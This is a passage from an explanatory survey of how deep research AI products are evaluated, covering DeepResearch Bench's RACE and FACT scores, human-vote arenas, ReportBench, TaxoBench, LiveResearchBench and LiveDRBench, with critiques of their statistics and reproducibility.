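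## DeepResearch Bench and Deep Research Comparator: grading long reports by model and by human vote

A report on whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars can't be marked right or wrong the way a BrowseComp answer can. One good report might estimate the returns from chargers at shopping centres, while another might find that most suburban drivers charge at home and advise against investing. Evaluators therefore have to judge how good each report is. DeepResearch Bench uses an LLM judge, while *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, has people vote between two reports.

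### A hundred tasks in 22 fields

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. To decide how many tasks each field should get, the researchers started from 96,147 queries people had typed into a chatbot with web search. The model DeepSeek-V3 picked out the 44,019 that needed several rounds of searching and analysis, then sorted them into 22 fields. Experts with a PhD or more than five years' experience wrote the tasks in proportion to the number of queries in each field.

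The mix of topics therefore reflects what people ask about, but the tasks are deliberately hard. Each field has between four and five tasks on average, so scores for a single field are unreliable.

Each report gets a score for quality, called RACE, and two for its citations, called FACT.

### RACE: points relative to another report

RACE works as follows:

1. For each task, the judge decides how much four qualities should count: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the weights.
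2. The judge writes specific criteria for each quality and gives each one a weight. For a task about remote work and office property, one criterion is whether the report covers differences between cities.
3. A model strips the citations from the report, because long or complex citation formats can affect the judge's scores.
4. The judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and gives both of them 0 to 10 points on every criterion.
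5. The software adds up the weighted points into a total S for the report and a total R for the reference. The final score is S/(S + R).

Du and colleagues added the reference report because the judge tended to score every report highly when it read them one at a time.

In the example below, the weights are ones that Du and colleagues show the judge for the charging-station task. The points are invented.

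| Quality | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The score is 7/(7 + 8) = 0.467, which the leaderboard would show as 46.7. A score of 50 means that the report earned as many points as the reference. Dividing the score by 100 minus the score gives the report's points as a share of the reference's, which here is 46.7/53.3, or about 87.5%.

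The formula narrows the gaps between scores. A report with half the reference's points gets 33.3, and in this example even a report with full marks would get only 55.6. Near 50, a two-point lead represents about 8% of the reference's points.

All the reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Gemini Deep Research, so a score of 50 means a system matched that version.

### FACT: whether the cited pages support the claims

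For FACT, a cheaper judge extracts each cited claim and its web address, and merges claims that state the same fact from the same page. The software then fetches the page's text, and the judge decides whether that text supports the claim.

Citation accuracy is the share of a report's cited claims that the cited pages support, averaged over all tasks. A report without citations scores zero. The number of effective citations is the average number of supported claims per report. If one report has 10 cited claims, nine of them supported, and another has 100, 80 of them supported, the first has higher citation accuracy (90% against 80%). The second has more effective citations (80 against 9), but also 20 claims that its sources don't support.

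Du and colleagues compared the judgments of the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human judgments on 100 claims. The two matched on 96% of the supported claims and 92% of the unsupported ones. If those rates hold in general, a report with perfect citations would score about 96%.

FACT does not check claims that have no citation. It also doesn't check whether the cited page is correct, so a report that faithfully cites an inaccurate source scores well.

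### Results from spring 2025

Du and colleagues collected the reports in April and May 2025, so all 16 systems they tested are now old. The table shows half of them.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
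| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.1 | 81.8% | 32.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 33.5 | 87.8% | 4.4 |

RACE can miss serious problems with citations because the judge doesn't receive them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonar Reasoning Pro had almost the same RACE score, but the cited pages supported 94% of Claude's claims and only 39% of Sonar's. Anyone who plans to rely on a report therefore needs a citation accuracy score as well as a RACE score.

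Google's product scored highest, but Google's models also wrote the reference reports and did the grading, which is an obvious reason to suspect bias. Gemini's score is close to 50, as expected when its reports are compared with earlier ones by the same product. However, the human scores described below closely followed RACE's averages, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

Research modes did better on DeepResearch Bench than in FutureSearch's tests, probably because the benchmark rewards the long reports they are built to produce. Gemini Deep Research scored almost 14 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. But Du and colleagues did not test FutureSearch's winner, ChatGPT with o3 and search.

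### Is the judge as good as an expert?

To check RACE, Du and colleagues asked more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant knowledge to score reports from four systems on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three people scored each report. They did not run this check on the English tasks.

The table shows how often each grading method preferred the same report in a pair as the experts did.

| Method | Agreement |
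|---|---|
| RACE | 71.3% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.1% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| A simple request for a score from 0 to 10 | 58.9% |
| One expert with another | 68.4% |

The reference report adds almost five points, while the weights that the judge works out for each task add practically nothing.

RACE agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that it is better than an expert. Suppose one report in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, about as often as they did here. The majority of three experts is right 90% of the time, so a judge as accurate as one expert would agree with the majority 74% of the time.

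Du and colleagues write that they compared RACE with the average of the three experts' scores, which works much like a majority vote. By that standard, RACE's 71.3% is slightly worse than a single expert's score. However, their percentages correspond to whole numbers of comparisons only if the total is 900, three times the number of report pairs, so they may have compared RACE with each expert separately. In that case, a judge as good as one expert would score 68%, and RACE would be slightly better. The sampling error is two or three points, so we can conclude only that RACE is about as good as one expert.

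Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE's scores and the experts'. They calculated it by averaging each of the four systems' scores over the 50 tasks and comparing those averages with the experts' averages. Simply asking for a score gave almost the same correlation, 0.989. On individual tasks, RACE's average correlation with the experts was only 0.60, even after the team left out 13 tasks on which the experts disagreed badly. RACE is therefore more useful for ranking systems over many tasks than for choosing between two reports on one subject.

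The human scores have their own weakness. Du and colleagues say that a thorough review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes, but their annotators spent about an hour and a half on four reports, or about 22 minutes each.

### A new judge in 2026

Google announced that it would withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, so the benchmark needed a new judge. The *DeepResearch Bench* repository records the switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on May 11, with GPT-5.4-mini for FACT. The maintainers had tested three candidates against the same human scores. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%.

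However, GPT-5.5's average scores for the four systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' averages, down from 0.995 for the old judge. This matters because the leaderboard ranks systems by their average scores. The drop is hard to interpret with only four systems, since two unrelated sets of four numbers would show a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

In its April 2026 news, the *DeepResearch Bench* repository lists the top scores under the old judge as 57.00 for Xiaoyi DeepResearch, 56.67 for CellCog Max and 56.23 for Grep Deep Research. An open-source agent, MS-Agent Agentic Insight v2, scored 55.31. A score of 57 means that the report earned about a third more points than the reference, so these systems had overtaken the Gemini product of a year earlier.

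Scores from GPT-5.5 are not comparable with those from the old judge. Suppose the old judge gives a report 7 points and the reference 8, for a score of 46.7. A stricter judge might give the same two texts 4 and 6, for a score of 40.0. Both rate the reference higher, but the report's score falls by almost seven points. The maintainers also changed how the software strips citations from very long reports. They kept separate leaderboards for the two judges during May 2026 and planned to maintain only the GPT-5.5 one from June.

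The choice of judge can shift scores even more, by 10 to 25 points according to Steel.dev's warning about *DRACO* (2026), whose tasks come from queries to a commercial product. Smaller shifts are easy to miss. OpenAI Deep Research scored 46.98 in DeepResearch Bench's launch results, but *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) quotes a leaderboard score of 46.45. The difference may come from the maintainers' July 2025 update to their grading setup.

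### What a leaderboard entry proves

Developers who want an official entry must send the raw reports, a temporary key that lets the maintainers run GPT-5.5, and a link for reproducing the results. The link must lead to the code if the system is open, but a product page or API is enough if it is closed.

With the raw reports, the maintainers can grade the text themselves instead of trusting the developer's score, and they can regrade it whenever the judge changes. They promised to regrade the launch results, so the reports that closed products produced in 2025 can still be compared fairly when GPT-5.5 is the judge.

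But regrading the reports doesn't show that the product would write equally good ones for a customer. A developer could run each task several times and submit the best report. The tasks are public and the repository includes grading criteria, so a developer could also tune a system to them. A link to a product page can't rule out either practice, especially when the product has changed since the test.

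### Scoring without a rival report

Sharma and colleagues call DeepResearch Bench circular because a model writes the criteria and another model's report serves as the standard. For ResearchRubrics, people wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. The criteria carry weights from −5 to 5, and a report's score depends on how well it meets them, not on a comparison with other reports.

The best products, from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They failed mainly by missing things that the task implied but didn't ask for, and by reasoning poorly about what they had found. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the user didn't ask about them. Such criteria depend heavily on who writes them. Sharma and colleagues' "experts" had strong science backgrounds and chose familiar topics, but they weren't specialists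 in each subject.

DeepResearch Bench II, from the team behind the original, takes its criteria from articles written by experts. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page lists 130 tasks with 9,287 criteria, or about 71 per task. Systems have to find the same information without consulting the source articles. The highest score on Mercor's leaderboard is 56.1%. Expert articles provide a firmer standard than another model's report, but a system earns no credit for a sound finding that the experts left out.

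*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) kept the original tasks but refined their prompts and added checklists. It argues that a grade for the final report doesn't adequately reflect how well a system searches and reasons.

### Grading one cell at a time

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form reports with tables. Each of its 100 tasks has eight rows for companies or similar entities and eight columns for questions about them. GPT-5.5 grades each of the 64 cells as 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 against a reference answer.

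On a sample of 200 cells, the grader's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If RACE's 71.3% agreement on pairs of reports has a chance level of 50%, its kappa is about 0.43. Graders are much more consistent about small questions with reference answers than about which of two long reports is better.

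To find out why systems fail, two annotators classified 500 failing cells. Only 14% of failures by the four strongest models, and 12% of those by the other five, came from not finding a source. One cell asked for the gross profit per vehicle of BYD, a Chinese carmaker. GPT-5.5 found the right figures but applied the profit margin of the car business to the whole company's revenue. The correct calculation is

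602 billion yuan × 20.2% / 4.27 million vehicles ≈ 28,500 yuan.

With total revenue of 777 billion yuan, the result is about 36,800 yuan, which is 29% too high. (Xie and colleagues describe the wrong answer as 34% too low, which doesn't fit their figures.) The grader gave the answer half a point. In a long report, a judge that looked only at coverage and style could easily have missed the mistake.

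Xie and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval is not the bottleneck is probably too strong. Even cells that only required looking up a published figure averaged 33%, compared with 26 to 28% for the other kinds. Each system had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls for a whole table, or 28 seconds and about three calls per cell, so some of the poor reasoning may have been due to haste.

GPT-5.5 came first with 33.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 31.8%. The two ran in different harnesses, and GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so this small lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better model.

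### Two anonymous reports, side by side

Another approach is to let the person who asked the question choose the better report. On Deep Research Comparator, a user types in any question, and the platform sends it to two systems picked at random. The user sees both systems' steps as they work, then the two reports side by side, without the systems' names. They then vote for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". Users can also mark each step, and any passage they highlight in the reports, as good or bad.

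In a trial, 17 students and industry researchers voted on 176 questions. The trial compared Perplexity Deep Research, GPT Researcher with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Simple DeepResearch, a baseline that the team built and ran with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| System | Score from votes | Steps marked good | Passages marked good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 74.7% | 88.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 90.7% | 90.4% |
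| Simple DeepResearch | 1000 | 90.3% | 78.9% |

(The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of votes. Their headings for steps and passages appear to be swapped, since only the reverse reading gives the percentages for steps that the paper reports.)

GPT Researcher won the vote on reports but had the lowest share of good steps. Deep Research Comparator attributes this to GPT Researcher running several searches in parallel and showing users short, abstract messages in a loose order. Developers decide what appears as a step, so the share of good steps partly depends on how well a system describes its work. The marks on passages match the overall ranking better, at least in that both put Simple DeepResearch last.

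Simple DeepResearch was at a disadvantage because it searched ClueWeb22, a collection of web pages from 2022, while GPT Researcher searched the live web. The votes compare complete systems, so they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Flash is a worse model for research.

### From votes to a ranking

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each system a strength and assumes that a system of strength a beats one of strength b with probability

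a/(a + b).

The software looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Leaderboards usually convert them to a scale on which the probability that A beats B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Only differences matter, so the team fixed the baseline at 1000.

GPT Researcher is 135 points above Simple DeepResearch. On the usual scale, that gives 1/(1 + 10^(−135/400)) = 0.69, so it should win about 69% of the votes between the two. Its 48-point lead over Perplexity corresponds to 57%.

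The model also uses indirect evidence. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's predicted odds against C are 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C. This works badly when preferences are circular, for example when people prefer A's style to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's.

RACE's formula has the same form, S/(S + R), but its result is a share of points, so a score of 57 doesn't mean that the judge prefers the report 57% of the time. If a judge always gave one report slightly more points, it would prefer that report every time, but the report would score barely above 50.

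If the 176 questions were split evenly among the three pairs, each pair had about 59 votes, and the standard error of a win rate was about 6.5 percentage points. GPT Researcher's lead over the baseline is probably real, but its lead over Perplexity could easily be due to chance.

An LLM judge put the three systems in the same order for clarity and for insight. The paper treats this as close agreement with the human ranking, but three systems have only six possible orders, and the clarity scores were within half a point of one another. The annotators agreed poorly with one another on four questions that all of them received.

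### What readers can and cannot judge

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Search Arena* that the person who asked a question is the best judge of whether the answer is useful, because nobody else knows exactly why they asked. Their collection of votes is much larger. Over seven weeks in 2025, 11,650 users chatted with 13 models that could search the web and cast more than 12,000 votes between anonymous answers. On a sample of 100 votes, outside experts agreed with the user 68% of the time when neither chose a tie, compared with 50% for random votes.

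Readers are much worse at judging whether the sources support the claims. Miroyan and colleagues added answer features to the Bradley-Terry model to see which ones were associated with winning.

| Feature of an answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| More claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 |
| More claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 |

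A positive coefficient means that users tended to prefer answers with more of that feature. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal answer would win about 58% of the time. Citations unrelated to the claim were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it, though the figures for both kinds of citation come from only about 800 conversations.

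These are correlations, so a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have other strengths. Length mattered less when users wanted a simple fact (0.156), which suggests that users don't reward length for its own sake. Search Arena answers were typically a few hundred words long, so the figures may differ for long reports.

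Checking sources is harder in a long report. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported claims per report in Du and colleagues' test. At one minute each, checking them would take almost two hours, about five times as long as the annotators spent on a whole report. FACT can check them all, but it can't measure whether the report answered the question the user had in mind.

The same limits apply to automatic graders that aim to reproduce human votes. *DR-Arena* reports that its automated ranking of six agents correlates with Search Arena's at 0.94. If voters reward irrelevant citations, a grader that matches them perfectly will reward those citations too.

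## ReportBench, TaxoBench and live benchmarks: testing closed products that change

Outsiders who test a commercial deep research product can read its reports, but they usually can't see its full search record or tell when the company has changed the model. Four benchmarks tested such products in 2025. ReportBench and TaxoBench compare the products' work with survey articles by human experts. LiveResearchBench and LiveDRBench let systems search the web as it changes.

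### ReportBench: requests made from published surveys

For *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 678 published survey articles and used 100 of them. A language model read each survey and wrote a request that the survey would answer perfectly. Each request includes a cutoff date, so a system should cite only papers the survey's authors could have read. In trials, some models ignored the date and consulted the survey itself, so the team added an instruction not to cite it.

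ReportBench compares a report's references with those of a survey paper. Precision is the share of the report's references that the survey also cites, and recall is the share of the survey's references that the report cites. GPT-4o checks whether each cited page supports the statement attached to it. For statements without a citation, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each search the web and vote three times on whether the statement is true.

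The team collected the products' answers by hand from OpenAI's and Gemini's web pages between July 14 and 25, 2025, much as FutureSearch did in its product tests. They made sure they were using OpenAI's standard version, which runs on o3, and that Gemini's "2.5 Pro" and "Deep Research" switches were both on. The base models all used the same Google search service and page reader, with at most five tool calls per request because longer runs would not fit in their context windows.

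| System | Reference precision | Reference recall | References per report | Cited statements per report | Cited statements with support | Uncited statements judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 38.5% | 3.3% | 9.9 | 88.2 | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| o3 | 29.9% | 3.1% | 12.3 | 16.2 | 31.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 14.5% | 3.6% | 32.4 | 96.2 | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.9% | 1.0% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 59.2% | 96.1% |
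| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 1.2% | 5.5 | 12.1 | 44.9% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.7% | 2.1% | 6.7 | 14.9 | 73.7% | 92.6% |

The recall figures are very low, but recall depends heavily on how many works a system lists. The surveys cite 153 works on average, so a report with ten references, all of them in the survey, would have a recall of only 6.5%.

OpenAI's product and o3 each found roughly four of the survey's references per report. But the product made more than five times as many cited statements, and its sources supported 79% of them, compared with 31% for o3. Li and colleagues infer that OpenAI added a separate writing stage to o3. That is plausible, but the product may simply have read more, because o3 could make only five tool calls and the product had no such limit. The limit can't fully explain o3's poor citations, since Claude Sonnet 4 had the same limit and did about as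 well as Gemini's product.

Gemini Deep Research cited nearly eight times as many works as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with lower precision and higher recall. The scores for uncited statements are less trustworthy because Gemini models were the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, but it also made half of the judgments on its own statements.

### TaxoBench: finding papers and organising them

A literature survey can fail because its author missed important papers or sorted them badly. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests for these failures separately, using 72 highly cited surveys about language models. Each survey contains a diagram that sorts papers into categories and subcategories. Together the diagrams cover 3,815 papers, or about 53 per survey.

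In Deep Research mode, a product receives only the topic and has to find papers and arrange them in a tree of categories. In Bottom-Up mode, a model receives the experts' list of papers and only has to arrange them, so poor search can't lower its score.

To measure the grouping, Zhang and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index. It looks at every pair of papers and checks whether the system and the expert agree on putting the two in the same category or in different ones. The index is

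(R − E)/(M − E),

where R is the share of pairs on which they agree, E is the agreement expected by chance and M is the highest possible agreement. Identical groupings score 100%, and random ones average zero.

Seven products ran in their own interfaces in November and December 2025.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Expert papers found per survey | Grouping, all expert papers | Grouping, found papers only |
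|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 20.9% | 29.3% | 11.1 | 4.1% | 39.7% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% | 8.1 | 2.1% | 45.2% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% | 6.8 | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% | 3.5 | 0.5% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% | 2.4 | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% | 2.3 | −0.1% | 41.4% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 | 0.3% | 58.2% |

Even the best product missed almost four-fifths of the papers the experts cited. Doubao was the worst at finding papers but came first in the last column. That column is a poor guide to organising ability, because two or three papers are much easier to sort than eleven.

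The products also received different instructions. Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao to list only papers available on the preprint site arXiv, so those three could not get credit for any others. Gemini's prompt described every field as "LLM alignment" because of a template error. These differences make the ranking less reliable, but they probably don't explain the large gap between OpenAI and Doubao.

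The headline scores may also be slightly too high. When the team ran each product three times, all seven had a lower average recall than their headline figure. OpenAI's average was 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

When given the experts' papers in Bottom-Up mode, current models scored between 22.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 34.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) on grouping at their lowest reasoning effort. Missing papers therefore seem to explain much of the products' failure on the full task. However, Bottom-Up mode tests models, not the seven products, so nobody knows how well the products would organise a complete list.

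The grouping score is not evidence that models organise papers worse than people do. Two graduate students sorted the papers from ten of the surveys, and their groupings agreed with each other at 22.9%, while the models agreed with the experts at 35.8%. The students did better on a measure that compares the whole chain of categories above each paper. After an adjustment for tree depth, they averaged 54.1%, while Kimi K3, the model with the best grouping on those surveys, scored 40.8%.

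### What the earlier models add

Zhang and colleagues also report Bottom-Up results for the previous generation of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best grouping score rose from 31.2% in that generation to 34.9% in the newer one, but the models' trees stayed too shallow. The experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels, and none of the 70 runs across both generations averaged more than 3.97. The shallow trees are therefore not specific to one version of one model, which matters when companies replace their models every few months.

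The prompt included an example tree with three levels, which might have encouraged shallow answers. Replacing it with a five-level example changed the depth of the answers by less than one level. When explicitly asked for about five levels, GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth, but its grouping score fell from 29.0% to 14.7% because it split the papers into tiny categories.

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, while GPT-5.5 scored 28.3% at the same setting.

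The earlier runs also exposed a fault that a table of scores would have hidden. Gemini 3 Pro gave identical outputs on all 72 surveys with its thinking mode on and off, because the service accepted the setting and ignored it. In later tests, the team recorded how many reasoning tokens each call returned. (The paper still lists different scores for the two Gemini settings, which identical outputs can't produce, so there must be a mistake somewhere in the records.)

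To test how well agents find papers, the team tried three newer agents instead of repeating the original test. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 found between 20.9% and 25.1% of the experts' papers. They listed 66 to 171 papers per survey, compared with 35 for OpenAI's product, and their precision was only 8% to 19%. The team ran these agents through APIs, replaced each survey's title with a description of the topic, and told the agents not to copy existing surveys. Because so much changed, the results can't show whether any product improved, but they do support the broader conclusion that agents miss most of the papers experts consider important.

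### LiveResearchBench: tasks that include today's date

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks that require current information. One is to write a report on artistic styles from ancient civilisations up to the present, and the software fills in the date of the test. The tasks state the audience, scope and format where these matter, so that systems don't lose points for interpreting a vague request differently.

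The benchmark uses checklists instead of a permanent answer key because the right answer can change. For a task about the US market for enterprise AI services, one item is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. A judge can check this on any date, but a report with the wrong figure could pass. *ScholarGym* (2026), which tests agents on finding academic papers, cites this lack of fixed answers as a reason checking is costly and noisy.

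GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 17 systems, and the table averages their scores by type of system.

| Type | Systems | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Claims have citations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 8 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 61.0 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
| Single-agent deep research | 5 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Multi-agent deep research | 4 | 77.7 | 65.9 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

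(These averages come from the scores of the individual systems. The paper's text gives 69.5 for multi-agent systems and 62.8 for single agents with web search, which don't match its own table.)

The GPT-5 results cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that dividing the work among several agents brings reliable gains. Two of the four multi-agent systems ran on GPT-5 and scored 72.9 and 73.7 overall, while GPT-5 as a single agent with web search scored 73.1. These two systems had higher citation scores than the single agent (81.4 and 77.2, against 69.0) but lower coverage (61.6 and 65.3, against 83.4). Grok 4 Heavy, a multi-agent product, did beat the single-agent Grok 4, by 72.3 to 69.4. These overall differences are smaller than the six-point gap between the multi-agent and single-agent groups, so much of that gap probably comes from the models in each group.

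One of the GPT-5 systems, Deerflow+, is also the team's own improved version of an open harness. The team added in-text citations and a check that each one matches an entry in the reference list, and the benchmark rewards both.

The single-agent deep research products covered the most material but left many claims without a source. OpenAI's product scored 85.0 for coverage and 30.9 for citations. The citation score mainly measures whether claims have citations, not whether the cited pages support them. In a separate test on market reports, the team counted broken links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims. GPT-5 averaged 65 errors per report, Grok 4 Deep Research averaged 74, and Open Deep Research averaged 92. Open Deep Research, one of the GPT-5 multi-agent systems, had the best citation score of the three in the main test. Because these errors are counts, not rates, a system that cites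 more has more chances to make mistakes.

Two rounds of LiveResearchBench with different dates aren't directly comparable, because both the tasks and the web have changed. Wang and colleagues also let systems retry when a report was poor or failed. Someone who reran the test without knowing how many retries each system had could get lower scores even if no product had changed.

### LiveDRBench: scoring the claims instead of the report

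*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's LiveDRBench, which grades only the facts that a system finds, not its writing. The benchmark has 100 questions about scientific papers, datasets, flight incidents, films and similar subjects. Many of them reverse an existing question. For example, a question about the properties of a material described in a paper becomes one that gives the properties and asks for the material and the paper. The team can make new questions from new papers in the same way.

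The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which AstaBench also uses to score lists of papers. A system that lists ten films, eight of them correct, when the full answer has twenty has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53. A claim can also have supporting claims, such as the paper that describes a material. Naming the right material with the wrong paper scores zero, because the system may have guessed or remembered the answer. OpenAI's product scored 0.74 for naming the papers and 0.50 for naming the materials, but only 0.31 when both had to be right.

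The products had no APIs at the time, so the team typed in every question. If a product asked for clarification, they told it to go ahead. The last column shows the average results of a reasoning model from the same company with ordinary web search, with each of the eight categories weighted by its number of questions.

| Company | Precision | Recall | F1, research product | F1, model with search |
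|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.17 (o4-mini) |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.07 (Sonar Reasoning) |
| Google | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The gaps between products and models don't show what the products' harnesses added, because the team limited the models to roughly 30 seconds of thinking and OpenAI's product ran on a different model from o4-mini. LiveDRBench did not test multi-agent systems as a separate group, so it can't answer the question that LiveResearchBench raises.

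Some questions had more correct answers than the team had expected. The team checked every claim from the tested systems by hand and added the correct ones to the answer key. This was fair to those systems, but if a system tested later finds a correct answer that nobody found in 2025, the automatic grader will count it as wrong until someone updates the key.

### Why outsiders can't simply run the test again

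A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. To judge whether outsiders could notice, *Silent Updates* (2026) asks whether the provider shows the exact version, includes a fingerprint or timestamp with each response, and keeps records of past versions. It also asks whether the terms of service allow users to publish test results. Li and colleagues could check which switches were on in Gemini's interface, but that wouldn't reveal an update during their twelve days of testing.

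Search indexes are also hidden. The benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses Tavily, a commercial search service that does not disclose its index or ranking method. The paper recommends running all agents within a short period and publishing the raw search responses so that others can replay them. Testers can run closed products within a short period, but they can rarely obtain the raw search responses.

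A result is hard to explain when a product shows only part of its work. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report, in conference slides also titled *Characterizing Deep Research*, that OpenAI's product covered 66% of the searches needed to answer a question and Gemini's covered 47%. For an earlier analysis of the products' searches, the team had to use the summarised reasoning shown on the chat pages, which they couldn't extract for one of the 20 questions. A product may therefore appear to search more because it shows more of its work.

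The tester's account can also affect the results. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that some closed models adapt to a user's past interactions. Search results can also vary by country. No one seems to have measured well how much either affects deep research reports, so testers should at least record the country, the subscription and whether the product's memory was on. A tester whose usage limit allows only a few reports a day needs weeks to run 100 tasks, and the product may change in the meantime.

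Sometimes the system is withdrawn altogether. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret prompts, measured eight model variants through a hosting provider. The provider withdrew four of them a month later, on July 15, 2026, and requests for them now return an error message that gives the retirement date. When a closed product is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can run it elsewhere. Researchers could still do so with one of the four models, Gemma 3 12B, because Google publishes its weights, though not necessarily with the same settings.

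### Repeating, re-grading and reproducing

Reproducing a result can mean running the same system again, grading its old reports again, or checking whether the conclusion still holds, and each requires different records.

| Attempt | What it can establish | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Whether the same system gets the same result | Exact model and harness versions, prompts, settings, limits, retries and stored search results |
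| Re-grade the outputs | Whether another judge gives the same reports similar scores | Full reports, text of the cited pages, questions, answer key or rubric, and instructions to the judge |
| Reproduce the conclusion | Whether a finding holds for new runs, systems or questions | A precise statement of the finding, the method for making questions, scoring code, test dates and the spread between runs |

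Outsiders can repeat a run properly only if they control the whole system. To help others repeat its comparisons, *PANINI-DR* (2026) records the fixed corpora, the shared model, the retrieval service, the run limits and any changes to rival systems. Even with a perfect record, outsiders can repeat a test of a closed product only if the company keeps the old version available.

Reports can still be re-graded after a product is gone, if someone kept them. The simplest check is to recalculate the scores from saved model responses or grades. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, archives every raw response, and its analysis scripts read only those files, so anyone who runs them should get the same numbers. Recalculating can expose a calculation error, like the mismatched averages in LiveResearchBench, but if the saved grades came from a poor judge, it will reproduce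 the judge's mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires grading the reports again.

Citation checks also require the text of the cited pages. ReportBench fetches each page when it grades a report, so it could mark a well-supported statement as unsupported if the page has since disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues published TaxoBench's data and scoring code but kept the products' reports in a private archive, because the reports contain proprietary outputs. Other researchers can therefore score new products in the same way, but they can't re-grade the seven from 2025, though they can re-grade the closed products in AstaBench.

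A benchmark's conclusions are often easier to reproduce than its runs. ReportBench, TaxoBench and LiveDRBench used different questions and scoring rules, and three separate teams ran them. In all three, OpenAI's product had higher precision than Gemini's (38.5% to 14.5%, 29.3% to 18.9%, and 62.9% to 30.9%, respectively). The faulty prompt used for Gemini weakens the TaxoBench result but doesn't affect the other two. The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's product was more precise in 2025, but it doesn't show how the two companies' current products compare.

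## DRACO, WANDR and DeepSearchQA: comparisons run by companies that sell the systems

Perplexity, Google, Microsoft and Parallel all sell deep research systems, and each has published a comparison with its competitors' systems. In every comparison covered here, the company that ran it came first. The results may be correct, since companies tend to publish when they are ahead and to build products for the kind of work they test. But readers need to know what choices each company made in its comparison.

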